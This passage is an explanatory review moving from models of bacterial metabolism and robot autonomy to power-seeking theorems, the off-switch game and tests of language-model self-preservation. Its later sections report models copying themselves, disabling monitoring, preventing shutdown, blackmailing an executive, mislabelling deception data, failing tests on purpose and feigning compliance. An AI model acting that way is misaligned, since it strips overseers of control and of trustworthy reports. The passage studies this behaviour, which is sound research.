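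Dodgson and colleagues make the stronger claim that their system learns without rewards or objective functions. Their description of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, contradicts this, because the prompt sets the model's overall goal as "to discover and free up space for future backups". Later prompts instruct the model to list strategies for acquiring space and carry them out. The training rule also works like a reward of 1 for every run that increases storage and 0 for every other.

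The experiment therefore shows that a language model can get better at a stated goal by training on its own successes, but not that selection gave the model a goal of its own. Researchers could look for such a goal by giving the trained models an unrelated task that doesn't mention storage or backups and seeing whether they still try to free space.

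## What do models of living agents and robots add?

In the storage experiment, people decided that free disk space would stand for survival, and in the Petri dish, Shkolnikov decided what would slow the life clock. The limits a bacterium must stay within come from its own chemistry rather than from anyone's choice. It falls apart if the reactions that keep it going run too slowly.

Some philosophers and biologists conclude that a bacterium has *norms* of its own, meaning standards by which its actions go well or badly for it. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, point out that a bacterium can fail to swim towards sugar, whereas it makes little sense to say a planet has failed to follow its orbit. A coffee machine can fail too, but only by the standards of the people who design or use it, so the same machine may be broken for one purpose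 and good for another.

### Systems that produce themselves

This view of life owes much to *autopoiesis*, or self-production, a theory by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system makes its own parts, which in turn sustain the system. A cell's reactions build its membrane, for example, and the membrane holds the reactions together. The cell is also *precarious*. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, use this word for a system whose individual processes would run down without the organisation of the whole. Unlike a rock, an organism lasts only by constantly renewing itself. The philosopher Hans Jonas therefore held that continuing to exist is a goal intrinsic to an organism.

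Self-production is all or nothing, so it doesn't explain how a living cell can be doing badly and then recover. Di Paolo added *adaptivity* to explain this. An adaptive system close to its limits responds differently depending on whether it is drifting towards or away from them, and it slows or reverses drift towards them. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe such additions as extensions of the original theory, and perhaps departures from it.

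Barandiaran and Egbert found this definition hard to apply because it doesn't specify how close to the limits is close enough, or how to measure a drift. They also noticed that some existing models imposed limits from outside and studied how an agent's behaviour could keep it within them, while others derived the limits from a simulated metabolism but left out behaviour. They built a model that includes behaviour and derives the limits from a simulated metabolism.

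### A cell in one equation

The model reduces a cell's metabolism to a single quantity, A, the concentration of all the chemicals that take part in it. These chemicals turn food, F, into more of themselves, and they also decay. With Barandiaran and Egbert's constants, A changes at the rate

F A²/2 − 0.075 A³ − A.

The first term is production from food, the second is the same reaction running backwards, and the third is decay. Production depends on the square of A, so a cell with little A makes very little more and decay wins. The equation gives a threshold for each food level:

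| Food level | The cell runs down if A is below | Otherwise A settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Any level | No stable level above 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.37 | 5.63 |
| 1.4 | 1.76 | 7.57 |
| 2.0 | 1.09 | 12.24 |

Below a food level of about 1.095, every cell eventually dies, however much A it starts with. Barandiaran and Egbert chose the reactions and their constants, which together determine this limit and the thresholds in the table. The limits are therefore intrinsic to the simulated cell only in the sense that its chemistry produces them.

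The cell's viability region is every state with A above 0. Barandiaran and Egbert divide it into three parts:

| Region | Fate of a cell there |
|---|---|
| Viable | It survives if the food level stays the same |
| Precarious | It dies if the food level stays the same, but more food could save it |
| Terminal | It dies however its surroundings change |

The terminal region exists because there is a limit to how fast food can reach the metabolism. For example, a membrane lets in only a certain amount at a time, so a cell with very little A may die before enough food gets through.

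For each precarious state, they calculate the slowest constant rise in food that would bring the cell back to the viable region in time. They call these values the *normative field*. A cell with plenty of A but little food around it needs only a slow rise because it has time, while a cell short of both needs a fast one. The field turns the all-or-nothing rule "don't die" into a measure of how much has to change and how soon.

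### What movement changes

A cell that can't move depends on its surroundings improving. Barandiaran and Egbert then let the cell swim, first like the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which runs in a straight line while food is increasing and otherwise tumbles to a random new heading. They show three such cells starting at different distances from the richest spot. One died before reaching enough food. Another moved the wrong way twice but survived, although it would have died if the food around it had stayed at the starting level.

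To make the analysis easier, they replaced this erratic swimming with a steady climb towards the food. The food level was 2 at the richest spot and fell with distance from it. A cell with A at 5, in a spot where the food level is 1.0, dies if it stays put. If it climbs, A falls to a little over 4 and then recovers, because the cell gets past the critical food level in time. A cell whose A has dropped below 1.09 can't recover even at the richest spot.

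Movement therefore divides the precarious region into an *adaptive* part, where the cell can save itself, and a *futile* part, where it can't, given how it moves and where the food is. The battery robot at distance 3 with charge 3 is in a futile state, though a person could save it by bringing the dock closer. The viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action keeps an agent alive, contains both the viable and the adaptive states, which Barandiaran and Egbert separate by whether the cell has to act to survive.

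They define *norm-following* behaviour as behaviour whose effects correlate positively with the normative field. A cell that swims towards food from a futile state is therefore following its norm, even though it will die. Counting survivors would miss this difference between acting well and surviving.

### Responding to food or to one's own condition

The swimming cell responds only to food and has no access to A. It follows its norm blindly, which works because more food is always better in the model. Barandiaran and Egbert suspect that full agency requires a closer link, in which the processes that make a state good or bad also influence what the cell does.

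Real bacteria may have such a link. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, distinguish three ways in which metabolism could relate to *chemotaxis*, movement guided by chemicals:

| Kind of chemotaxis | What guides movement in the short term |
|---|---|
| Metabolism-independent | Sensors for particular chemicals |
| Metabolism-dependent | Sensors and pathways that the metabolism influences |
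| Metabolism-based | The metabolism itself, with no specialised sensors |

In the 1960s the biologist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use and ignores others that it consumes in large amounts. Most researchers concluded that its metabolism plays no part in steering. Later experiments suggested that metabolism can play a part in some bacteria. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* isn't attracted to chemicals that resemble its foods but that it can't use. If experimenters block its metabolism of one food, it stops swimming towards that food but still swims towards others. A later group also observed that *E. coli* is attracted to glycerol, one of the chemicals that Adler had found it consumed but ignored.

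Egbert and colleagues simulated the metabolism-based kind. Their cell has no sensors, and its chance of tumbling is proportional to the concentration of the chemical its metabolism produces. When the metabolism runs fast, the cell tumbles constantly and stays roughly where it is. When the metabolism slows, the cell runs and ends up somewhere else. This is enough to gather cells in places that favor the metabolism. The chemical's concentration combines the effects of everything that helps or harms the metabolism, much as an animal's reserves served as a cue to the food supply in the winter foraging model.

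Neither food sensors nor metabolism can guide a cell well in every situation. A cell with only food sensors can starve beside a chemical that resembles food, while a cell guided only by its metabolism gets no warning of a danger until its metabolism has changed. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simple versions of the two kinds of guidance in a model and found situations in which each failed to prolong survival. A simple switch between them could combine them effectively. Some bacteria, including *E. coli*, show signs of using both.

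### Dying on the way to a healthy state

Barandiaran and Egbert's cell has one internal variable, so its regions fit on a flat map. McShaffrey and Beer worked out how to draw such maps for any number of variables and for several agents at once. Their maps separate states that lead to the agent's death (*transiently viable*) from states that let it live forever (*asymptotically viable*).

Researchers usually map a system's long-run behaviour by finding its *attractors*, the states or cycles it settles into, and the starting points that lead to each. McShaffrey and Beer's simplest model shows why this isn't enough. In this model, a cell contains two molecules, each of which speeds up production of the other. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1 and bursts if the two concentrations add up to more than 20.

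The model has one attractor, with concentrations of about 13.8 and 4.7. Their sum is 18.5, below the limit of 20 at which the cell bursts. A cell that starts with concentrations of 10 and 8, a total of 18, bursts before it reaches the attractor. The first molecule builds up faster than the second decays, so the total passes 20 after about 8 time units. An ordinary analysis would miss this and predict that the cell settles at the attractor.

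McShaffrey and Beer find the boundary between such starting points and the safe ones by examining the limit itself. At some points on the limit, the cell is moving outwards and dies, and at others it is moving back inside. Between them is a point where the cell moves exactly along the limit. If a cell at that point goes on to survive, they trace its path backwards in time. This path, which they call a *mortality manifold*, separates the cells that burst from those that narrowly avoid bursting.

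Models of living agents and robots add two kinds of boundary to those that ordinary analysis provides. An *ordering manifold* separates deaths by cause and starts from a point where the agent would break two limits at once. A *collapse manifold* applies when one agent's death changes the prospects of the others. Together, all these boundaries form a *viability portrait*, a complete map of which agents die, from what cause and in which order.

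In McShaffrey and Beer's second model, the same cell can move along a line with one food at each end, and it heads for whichever food it needs more. They simulated a million starting points at each of nine positions. In the simulations, the states leading to the two kinds of starvation appeared to lie in many separate bands. The portrait showed that the bands were connected, with a single twisted surface separating the states that lead to one kind of starvation from those that lead to the other. It also showed two thin fatal regions, near the lower limits, that the simulations had missed. An engineer who certified an agent by testing many starting states could miss such regions too.

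The third model has two cells that share a food source and influence each other's production. Each contains one type of molecule, whose concentration must stay between 0.1 and 10. Alone, Cell 1 can't survive, because it runs down if it starts below 2.49 and bursts if it starts above. Cell 2 survives alone if it starts above 3.15. Together they can settle at 7.17 and 4.71, because Cell 2 keeps Cell 1's production to about two thirds of what it would be alone. Cell 1's long-term survival therefore depends on having a neighbour, which studying Cell 1 alone would not reveal.

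Complete portraits become impractical for large groups, since ten agents have 1,024 possible combinations of living and dead. Random disturbances will eventually kill any agent, so no state is safe forever. Early work by McShaffrey and Beer suggests that moderate noise blurs a mortality manifold into a band across which expected lifespan changes steeply.

McShaffrey and Beer's method also takes the viability limits as given. They chose 0.1 and 20 by hand, whereas Barandiaran and Egbert derived their cell's thresholds from its chemistry. A viability portrait can therefore show in detail what will happen to an agent without establishing whether its norms come from the agent itself or from the modeler.

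### A robot that plans its own days

Robotics researchers have adopted terms used to describe the autonomy of living things. In *PEPA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) aim for "persistent autonomy", in which a robot generates its own goals and keeps itself working over long periods. Their robot has four legs with wheels and an arm for pressing lift buttons. A user gives it a personality in three plain-language sentences. At the end of each day, a large language model reviews what happened, writes goals for the next day and adjusts the robot's reward. A much smaller model on the robot chooses each action.

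In an office building, the robot rode lifts, recharged itself and climbed or descended stairs successfully in all ten trials. An otherwise similar navigation method that assumed a fixed floor height failed in all ten. These trials tested only the robot's skills. Liu and colleagues judged long physical trials too costly and risky, so they used a simulator to test how long the robot could stay in operation. Each simulated action used charge at a rate based on measurements from the real robot, and the day ended in failure if the battery reached 0%.

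The simulated robot was tested with five personalities: Lazy, Playful, Cautious, Working and Curious. With each one, it ran out of charge on the first day. By the third day, it lasted the full 24 hours with every personality and finished with 72% to 100% of its charge. Its goals had become more conservative. With the Playful personality, for example, it had raised the battery level at which it stopped exploring from 35% to 40%.

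| System | Average survival on day 3 | Time per decision | Calls to the cloud per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model makes every decision | 24 hours | 25.64 seconds | 320.6 |
| Small model does everything | 2.85 hours | 3.54 seconds | 0 |
| PEPA | 24 hours | 0.15 seconds | 1 |

The comparison supports dividing the work between a large model that reflects once a day and a small one that acts. It doesn't show that personality helps a robot survive, because all three systems had personalities. The robots also learned from running out of battery, which was possible only because the simulation continued for them the next day.

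Another test suggests that a user's instruction could outweigh a robot's need to save charge. Liu and colleagues told each simulated robot to explore while its battery was low, and repeated this ten times. No personality chose to rest in more than three of the ten trials, and Lazy never did.

### Are a machine's norms its own?

Di Paolo and Iizuka would not count such a robot as autonomous. They argue that if a designer fully specifies what a system is, and the system can't rebuild itself through its own activity, it can only follow the laws in its design. Learning doesn't change this, because the designer also fixed how it learns and how much it can learn. They define an autonomous system as a set of processes that depend on one another and together sustain an identity under precarious conditions. A robot's frame and motors don't meet this definition, since they remain intact when the power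 goes off.

They also argue that letting a machine choose its own goals isn't enough, and built an example to show why. A simulated agent could catch either falling circles or falling diamonds, depending on an external signal. They replaced the signal with a small oscillating circuit, whose output depended on its own rhythm and on what the agent saw. The agent now seemed to choose its goals, and an observer might have called it capricious. But the circuit could just as well have been in another room, controlling the agent remotely. The same criticism applies to PEPA, because its goals are written by a model on a remote server, guided by a personality that the user wrote.

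One reply is that engineers can design the conditions in which an autonomous system forms, instead of designing the system itself. Di Paolo and Iizuka accept this and see no contradiction in artificial autonomy, but they warn that this approach may require more skill from the designer. In an experiment they describe, researchers wanted to evolve robots that would use a light to find a target. The light was near the target in half the trials and far from it in the rest, so the robots evolved to ignore the light and always search in the same direction, which succeeded half the time. The robots learned to use the light only after the researchers temporarily rewarded them for approaching it.

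Another reply is that self-production doesn't have to be chemical. A habit or a pattern of brain activity might also sustain itself and disappear if it isn't repeated. Di Paolo and Iizuka explored this with a simulated robot that could approach either of two lights. Its artificial neurons had two ranges of stable activity, one associated with each light, and its connections changed whenever activity left both ranges. Across 100 trials with both lights present, the robot approached light B for the first 25, then light A for about 35, and then switched again. Sometimes it kept to its preferred light wherever the lights were, and at other times its choice depended on their positions.

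Di Paolo and Iizuka consider the robot an improvement on the oscillating circuit because no separate module chose its goal. They still don't call the robot autonomous, because they fixed the two stable ranges themselves and artificial evolution tied each range to a light. They leave open whether an identity of this kind is possible in a system that doesn't physically build itself.

A different objection is that organisms don't choose their design either. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a trait's norms come from its evolutionary history, so a heart is defective if it doesn't do what selection favoured hearts for doing. On this view organisms inherit their norms, and a machine shaped by selection might have similar ones. Barandiaran and Egbert describe the opposing position, that selection favours a trait because it already helps keep an organism alive. Their cell fits that position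 because its thresholds depend on its present chemistry, not its ancestry.

One can also doubt that organisms have norms at all. *Enactivism*, Di Paolo's school of thought, treats purpose and value as real features of living things. *Living systems* finds that enactivism and Maturana's original theory differ on whether biology needs the language of purpose and value. Barrett argues that enactivists have left the nature of value ambiguous since they first tied purpose to self-production, and that adding adaptivity did not resolve this. Di Paolo and Iizuka's defence relies partly on Jonas's argument that people know life has purposes because they are alive themselves. This argument will not persuade someone who doubts that people's feeling of purpose is good evidence that bacteria have purposes.

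The dispute matters less for predicting behaviour than it may seem to. Barandiaran and Egbert stress that a norm only describes what a system would have to do to avoid dying, so it isn't a mechanism and has no causal effect of its own. A cell that has its own norms can still swim the wrong way and die. If its learning rule or instructions lead it to, even a robot with no norms of its own can learn to return to its charger or to resist being switched off.

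## Why would an agent with another goal keep itself running?

A robot that earns reward for collecting cans returns to its dock because it can't collect cans with a flat battery. It also can't collect them if someone switches it off. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that systems with goals would tend to protect themselves from harm, protect their goals from change and acquire resources, even if nobody had designed them to.

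Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued briefly that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the example. If the machine expects its maker to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill its maker, because a goal that covers only chess assigns no negative value to murder.

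The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the general idea *instrumental convergence*. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of another goal. Bostrom expected many intelligent agents to pursue certain instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, because these would help with a wide range of final goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this combines two claims, that staying on would help with most goals and that agents with those goals will try to stay on. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The chess robot has only one goal, so it has nothing to weigh against staying on.

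### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines "most goals" precisely and proves a version of the first claim. A small example shows how the proof works. A robot can either let its operator switch it off permanently or go to one of three rooms and stay there forever. Each of the four outcomes has its own reward per step, and the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The robot knows the rewards and picks the outcome with the highest one.

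Each of the four outcomes has a 1 in 4 chance of having the highest reward, so the robot accepts shutdown for 1 in 4 assignments of rewards and avoids it for the other 3 in 4. It needs no built-in aversion to being off, because three of the four outcomes require it to stay on.

Counting gives the same fraction. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any list of rewards, shuffling it among the states and comparing how many of the shuffled versions make each choice the better one. With 99 rooms, staying on would be better in 99% of the assignments.

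They call what the robot keeps by staying on *power*, meaning the ability to achieve a range of goals. If V\*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can get from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is how much each step counts compared with the one before, then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where the average E is over possible goals. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Power in this sense need not involve power over people.

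### What "most" covers

"Most" in this result means most goals in a fixed environment. A particular robot always accepts shutdown if shutdown gives it the highest reward and always avoids it otherwise, so 75% is not its chance of resisting. The result concerns which goals make staying on worthwhile. It does not identify unconditional actions, which help in every environmental state, and a robot that wants to stay on still has to find out which actions will achieve this.

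The shutdown result applies to policies that maximise average reward per step over an endless future, in an environment with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. It also requires shutdown to be an absorbing state, meaning one the agent can never leave. For most goals, such a policy doesn't end up staying forever in a given spot, such as the middle of a room, although the agent may pass through it. The agent can't pass through shutdown, so a policy that ends up elsewhere has to avoid it completely.

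Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player that dies can reach only one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

However, people don't choose goals for machines by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward and that some goals are more likely than others. A designer can also make shutdown the most rewarding outcome. For example, death is the most rewarding outcome for AIXI when all its rewards in life are negative.

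### From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorem applies to *optimal* policies, the best possible ones for each goal. Training rarely finds the best policy, and the agent it produces may not be pursuing the training reward. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies but did not prove it.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) proved a version of this result for trained agents under several further assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal. More than one goal may fit that behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted equally well. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

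Training also doesn't limit the rewards a goal gives to states the agent never visited. Suppose a goal that fits the training makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep revisiting gives another goal that fits equally well but makes staying on the best choice. If there are n such states, each goal that makes shutdown the best choice can be turned into n different goals that make staying on the best choice. Staying on is therefore the best choice under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training, which is again 3 in 4 if n is 3.

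In this version, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. If each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, staying in one state forever is worth ten times that state's reward per step, which gives staying on a further advantage.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, that the agent gives a lot of weight to the future, and that the new situation can't lead back to any state seen in training. The most doubtful assumption is that training picks at random from the goals that fit, because training methods and data may make some of those goals much more likely than others.

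Thorstad illustrates this with his own values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give him a robber's values, but it isn't just luck that he doesn't have them. Adding blackmail and murder greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, without making him more likely to commit a crime. Counting permutations is informative about an agent only if its training could easily have produced the permuted goals.

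### How many outcomes is shutdown?

The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If the robot can settle in any of nine Dreamland states or three rooms, 3 in 4 reward assignments favour Dreamland.

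Anyone who accepts this conclusion must also accept that offering agents Dreamland is an easy way to make them harmless. The counting argument works only if any state could just as easily have had any other state's reward. That requirement conflicts with the natural objection that sheep-counting states are so alike that a sensible agent would give them all similar rewards.

Goals about the world raise a similar problem. A tree-planting robot's goal may include how many trees are standing after it is shut down. Many different futures could follow its shutdown, and some of them may serve that goal better than anything the robot could achieve by staying on.

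Another philosopher, Gallow, is more sceptical. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he found that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that he also found a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, but none towards self-preservation. He concludes that such an agent is no more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival.

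*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a similar random agent, which maximises a randomly generated utility function, to represent ignorance about an agent's final goals. This is a reasonable starting point if nothing is known about the agent. But people usually know a good deal about how they trained a system, and that knowledge should count for more than the number of possible goals.

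### When a robot would leave its off switch alone

The can-collecting robot gains nothing from letting someone switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that instead aims to do whatever is best for a human but isn't certain what that is.

The robot has thought of an action. It can take the action at once without asking the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

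Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human to decide is worth 7 on average, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot accepts being switched off because the human's decision is evidence that the action would have been a mistake.

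Real people make errors. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 10(p − ε) and acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is therefore better whenever ε is less than 1 − p.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Waiting is better if the human errs |
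|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | Less than 30% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | Less than 5% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never |

In this example, the robot should defer to the human as long as the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For an imperfect human, they assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then

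Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with π′. The second part is the loss the robot would expect if the switch were pressed at random.

Resisting an off switch isn't always wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

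Uncertainty also has a drawback. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will keep deferring and be too inefficient to be useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this inefficiency was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. In their model, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. The approach also fails for a robot that doesn't care what the human wants, however uncertain it is about other things.

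### The first tests on language models

A language model learns to continue text written by people, and further training turns it into an assistant. It isn't built to maximise a known reward in a small set of states, so researchers can't identify its goals directly, if it has any. Instead, they put it in situations where someone is about to shut it down or replace it and record what it does.

Chin reviews the early tests. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research reported on tests in which OpenAI's o1 model was given a strongly worded goal and then found messages about its replacement. The model tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable its monitoring in less than 1%.

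In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Palisade later made the instructions stricter, which reduced resistance in most models, but Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time.

The same year, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Several models tried to blackmail an executive who was planning to shut them down. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to reach their goals, and Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use. In May 2026 the company reported that training on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI had cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.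 More recent Claude models have a blackmail rate at or near zero on the original test.

These tests showed that models can behave this way, but each used only a few situations, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Fifteen models, 142 scenarios

Zhang and colleagues designed SurvAIval, published in November 2026, to compare many conditions within one setup. It has 142 scenarios covering nine types of decision, such as accepting shutdown, handing work to a replacement or reporting one's own fault. In each, a simulated person leaves the decision to the agent, which can act through simulated software tools. Two other language models judge whether the agent showed self-preservation, and fixed rules check the record of its tool use for whether the person got the outcome they needed.

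The self-preservation rate was 26.4% overall and ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models from the same developer could also differ widely. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest. In 70% of the episodes with self-preservation, the outcome the person needed never happened.

The definition of self-preservation is broad. Zhang and colleagues count handing a decision back to the person as delay, because the person had delegated it, but they accept that deferring can be reasonable. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in 43% of its self-preservation cases. It is harder to excuse the 35% of all episodes with self-preservation in which the agent promised to take the required step and never did. Someone who read only the conversation could have mistaken this for compliance.

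The rate of self-preservation also varied with the type of decision. Agents showed self-preservation in 69% of episodes when asked to give up access or computing resources, while the rate for shutdown was near the middle of the range.

### Does the agent protect itself or its work?

To find out what raises these rates, Zhang and colleagues changed one condition at a time in 12 scenarios. The stakes for the agent had the biggest effect. Self-preservation blocked the required outcome in 24% of episodes when the agent faced permanent deletion, compared with 12% when it faced a restricted mode that kept its configuration and data.

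Lowering the stakes reduced the share of episodes in which agents cited their own fate from 10% to 3%, but the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the share of episodes in which agents cited the task and did not change how often they cited their own fate.

An agent that cared only about its task would also have some reason to prefer restriction to deletion, because a restricted agent may still finish the task. But if that were the explanation, episodes in which the agent cited its task should also have become less common. This evidence is only suggestive, because it relies on the agent's stated reasons.

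Matched pairs of scenarios give more direct evidence. The two scenarios in a pair present the same decision but differ in who or what it would harm.

| Decision | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a deception detector | It will monitor the agent: 21% | It will monitor another agent or a person: 7% |
| Take a knowledge test | A high score means the agent's deletion: 24% | The score changes nothing: 5% |
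| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a clinic's only notes: 54% | It holds no such notes: 10% |
| Decide which services survive a cost cut | The rule removes an ordinary tool: 64% | The rule removes the agent: 51% |

The percentages measure how often the agent resisted, for example by labelling deceptive transcripts as honest or deliberately failing the test. In the first two pairs, agents resisted more when they themselves would be harmed. In the third, concern for the clinic affected resistance much more than the agent's own deletion did.

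In the last pair, agents broke the rule in 51% of episodes when they would otherwise be removed and in 64% when an ordinary tool would be, a difference that could be due to chance. Most or all of the 51% may therefore have nothing to do with agents protecting themselves. A researcher who ran only the first version would have seen apparent self-preservation in 51% of episodes, which is why such comparisons are needed.

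The 12 scenarios used to test individual conditions all follow the same pattern. The simulated person also stays silent after handing over the decision, while a real person might object when the agent stalls. The effects varied between models. Lower stakes cut outcome-blocking self-preservation by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but hardly changed it for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Language models that run out of energy

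In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents run by eight language models in a simulated world with no operator or off switch. The world is a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gains 50 when it reaches a food source. The researchers gave the agents no goal, but told them in the prompt that they would die if their energy ran out and that they could share energy or attack and kill other agents for it.

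In one experiment, two agents with 20 units of energy each started next to each other in a world without food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

The researchers then added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may have come from a genuine survival instinct, since they became rarer when the agent was told it was in a game. The drop fits role-play equally well, because a model acting out a story should change its behaviour when the story changes.

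All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times without the extra sentence and once with it, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

Another experiment tested whether agents would risk their survival to complete a task. The agents had 20 steps to collect treasure to the north, and in one version they had to cross a poison zone. The prompt included a warning that they would "die soon" after stepping into it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the instruction in 33.3% of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 83.3% of trials. When the route was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini complied in all trials.

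An agent that turned back may have been protecting itself, or it may have concluded that it would die before reaching the treasure and that entering the poison would achieve nothing. The fully compliant models got only about half as far north on the poisoned route as on the safe one. A better test would guarantee that the agent could deliver the treasure before it died. This would separate the two motives, as Altman's prize at a spot of no return does.

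### Four ways to read the behaviour

One explanation is that the models have learned a preference for continuing to run. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that human writing is full of reasoning about survival and that models absorb it in training. The effect of stakes and the first two matched pairs fit this explanation best, since agents behaved differently when only their own fate had changed. But a preference that appears in a few kinds of scenario could be a narrow habit, and researchers would have to find it across many unrelated situations to show that it is a lasting aim.

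The task may also drive the behaviour. Chin reports Palisade's suggestion that training on maths and coding problems mainly rewards correct final answers, which may teach models to work around obstacles. A shutdown in the middle of a problem is one such obstacle. This would explain why clear instructions to allow shutdown reduced o3's resistance so much, and why agents in SurvAIval cited the task less often when the work could go on without them. A model could learn this habit without reasoning that it needs to survive.

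Role-play is a third possibility. A prompt about an AI facing deletion resembles many stories in which the AI fights back, and the model may continue the story. Zhang and colleagues suspect something similar in Qwen3.8-27B, whose reasoning kept returning to its assigned goal. In 17 of its 26 self-preservation episodes with saved reasoning, the model planned to hide what it was doing. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an agent playing a role can cause real harm if it has access to tools.

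The behaviour could instead be an artefact of the test. A model may notice that it is being tested and respond to that rather than to the situation described. Zhang and colleagues note that in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the samples where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This suggests that tests can underestimate the behaviour.

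Recognising the test made less difference in SurvAIval. Kimi K3 described the episode as a probable test in its saved reasoning in 95% of cases, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 98%, yet they still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48%. Telling agents that they were being evaluated lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Other artefacts are still possible. For example, a model that ends a conversation too early because it lacks skill can look as if it is stalling.

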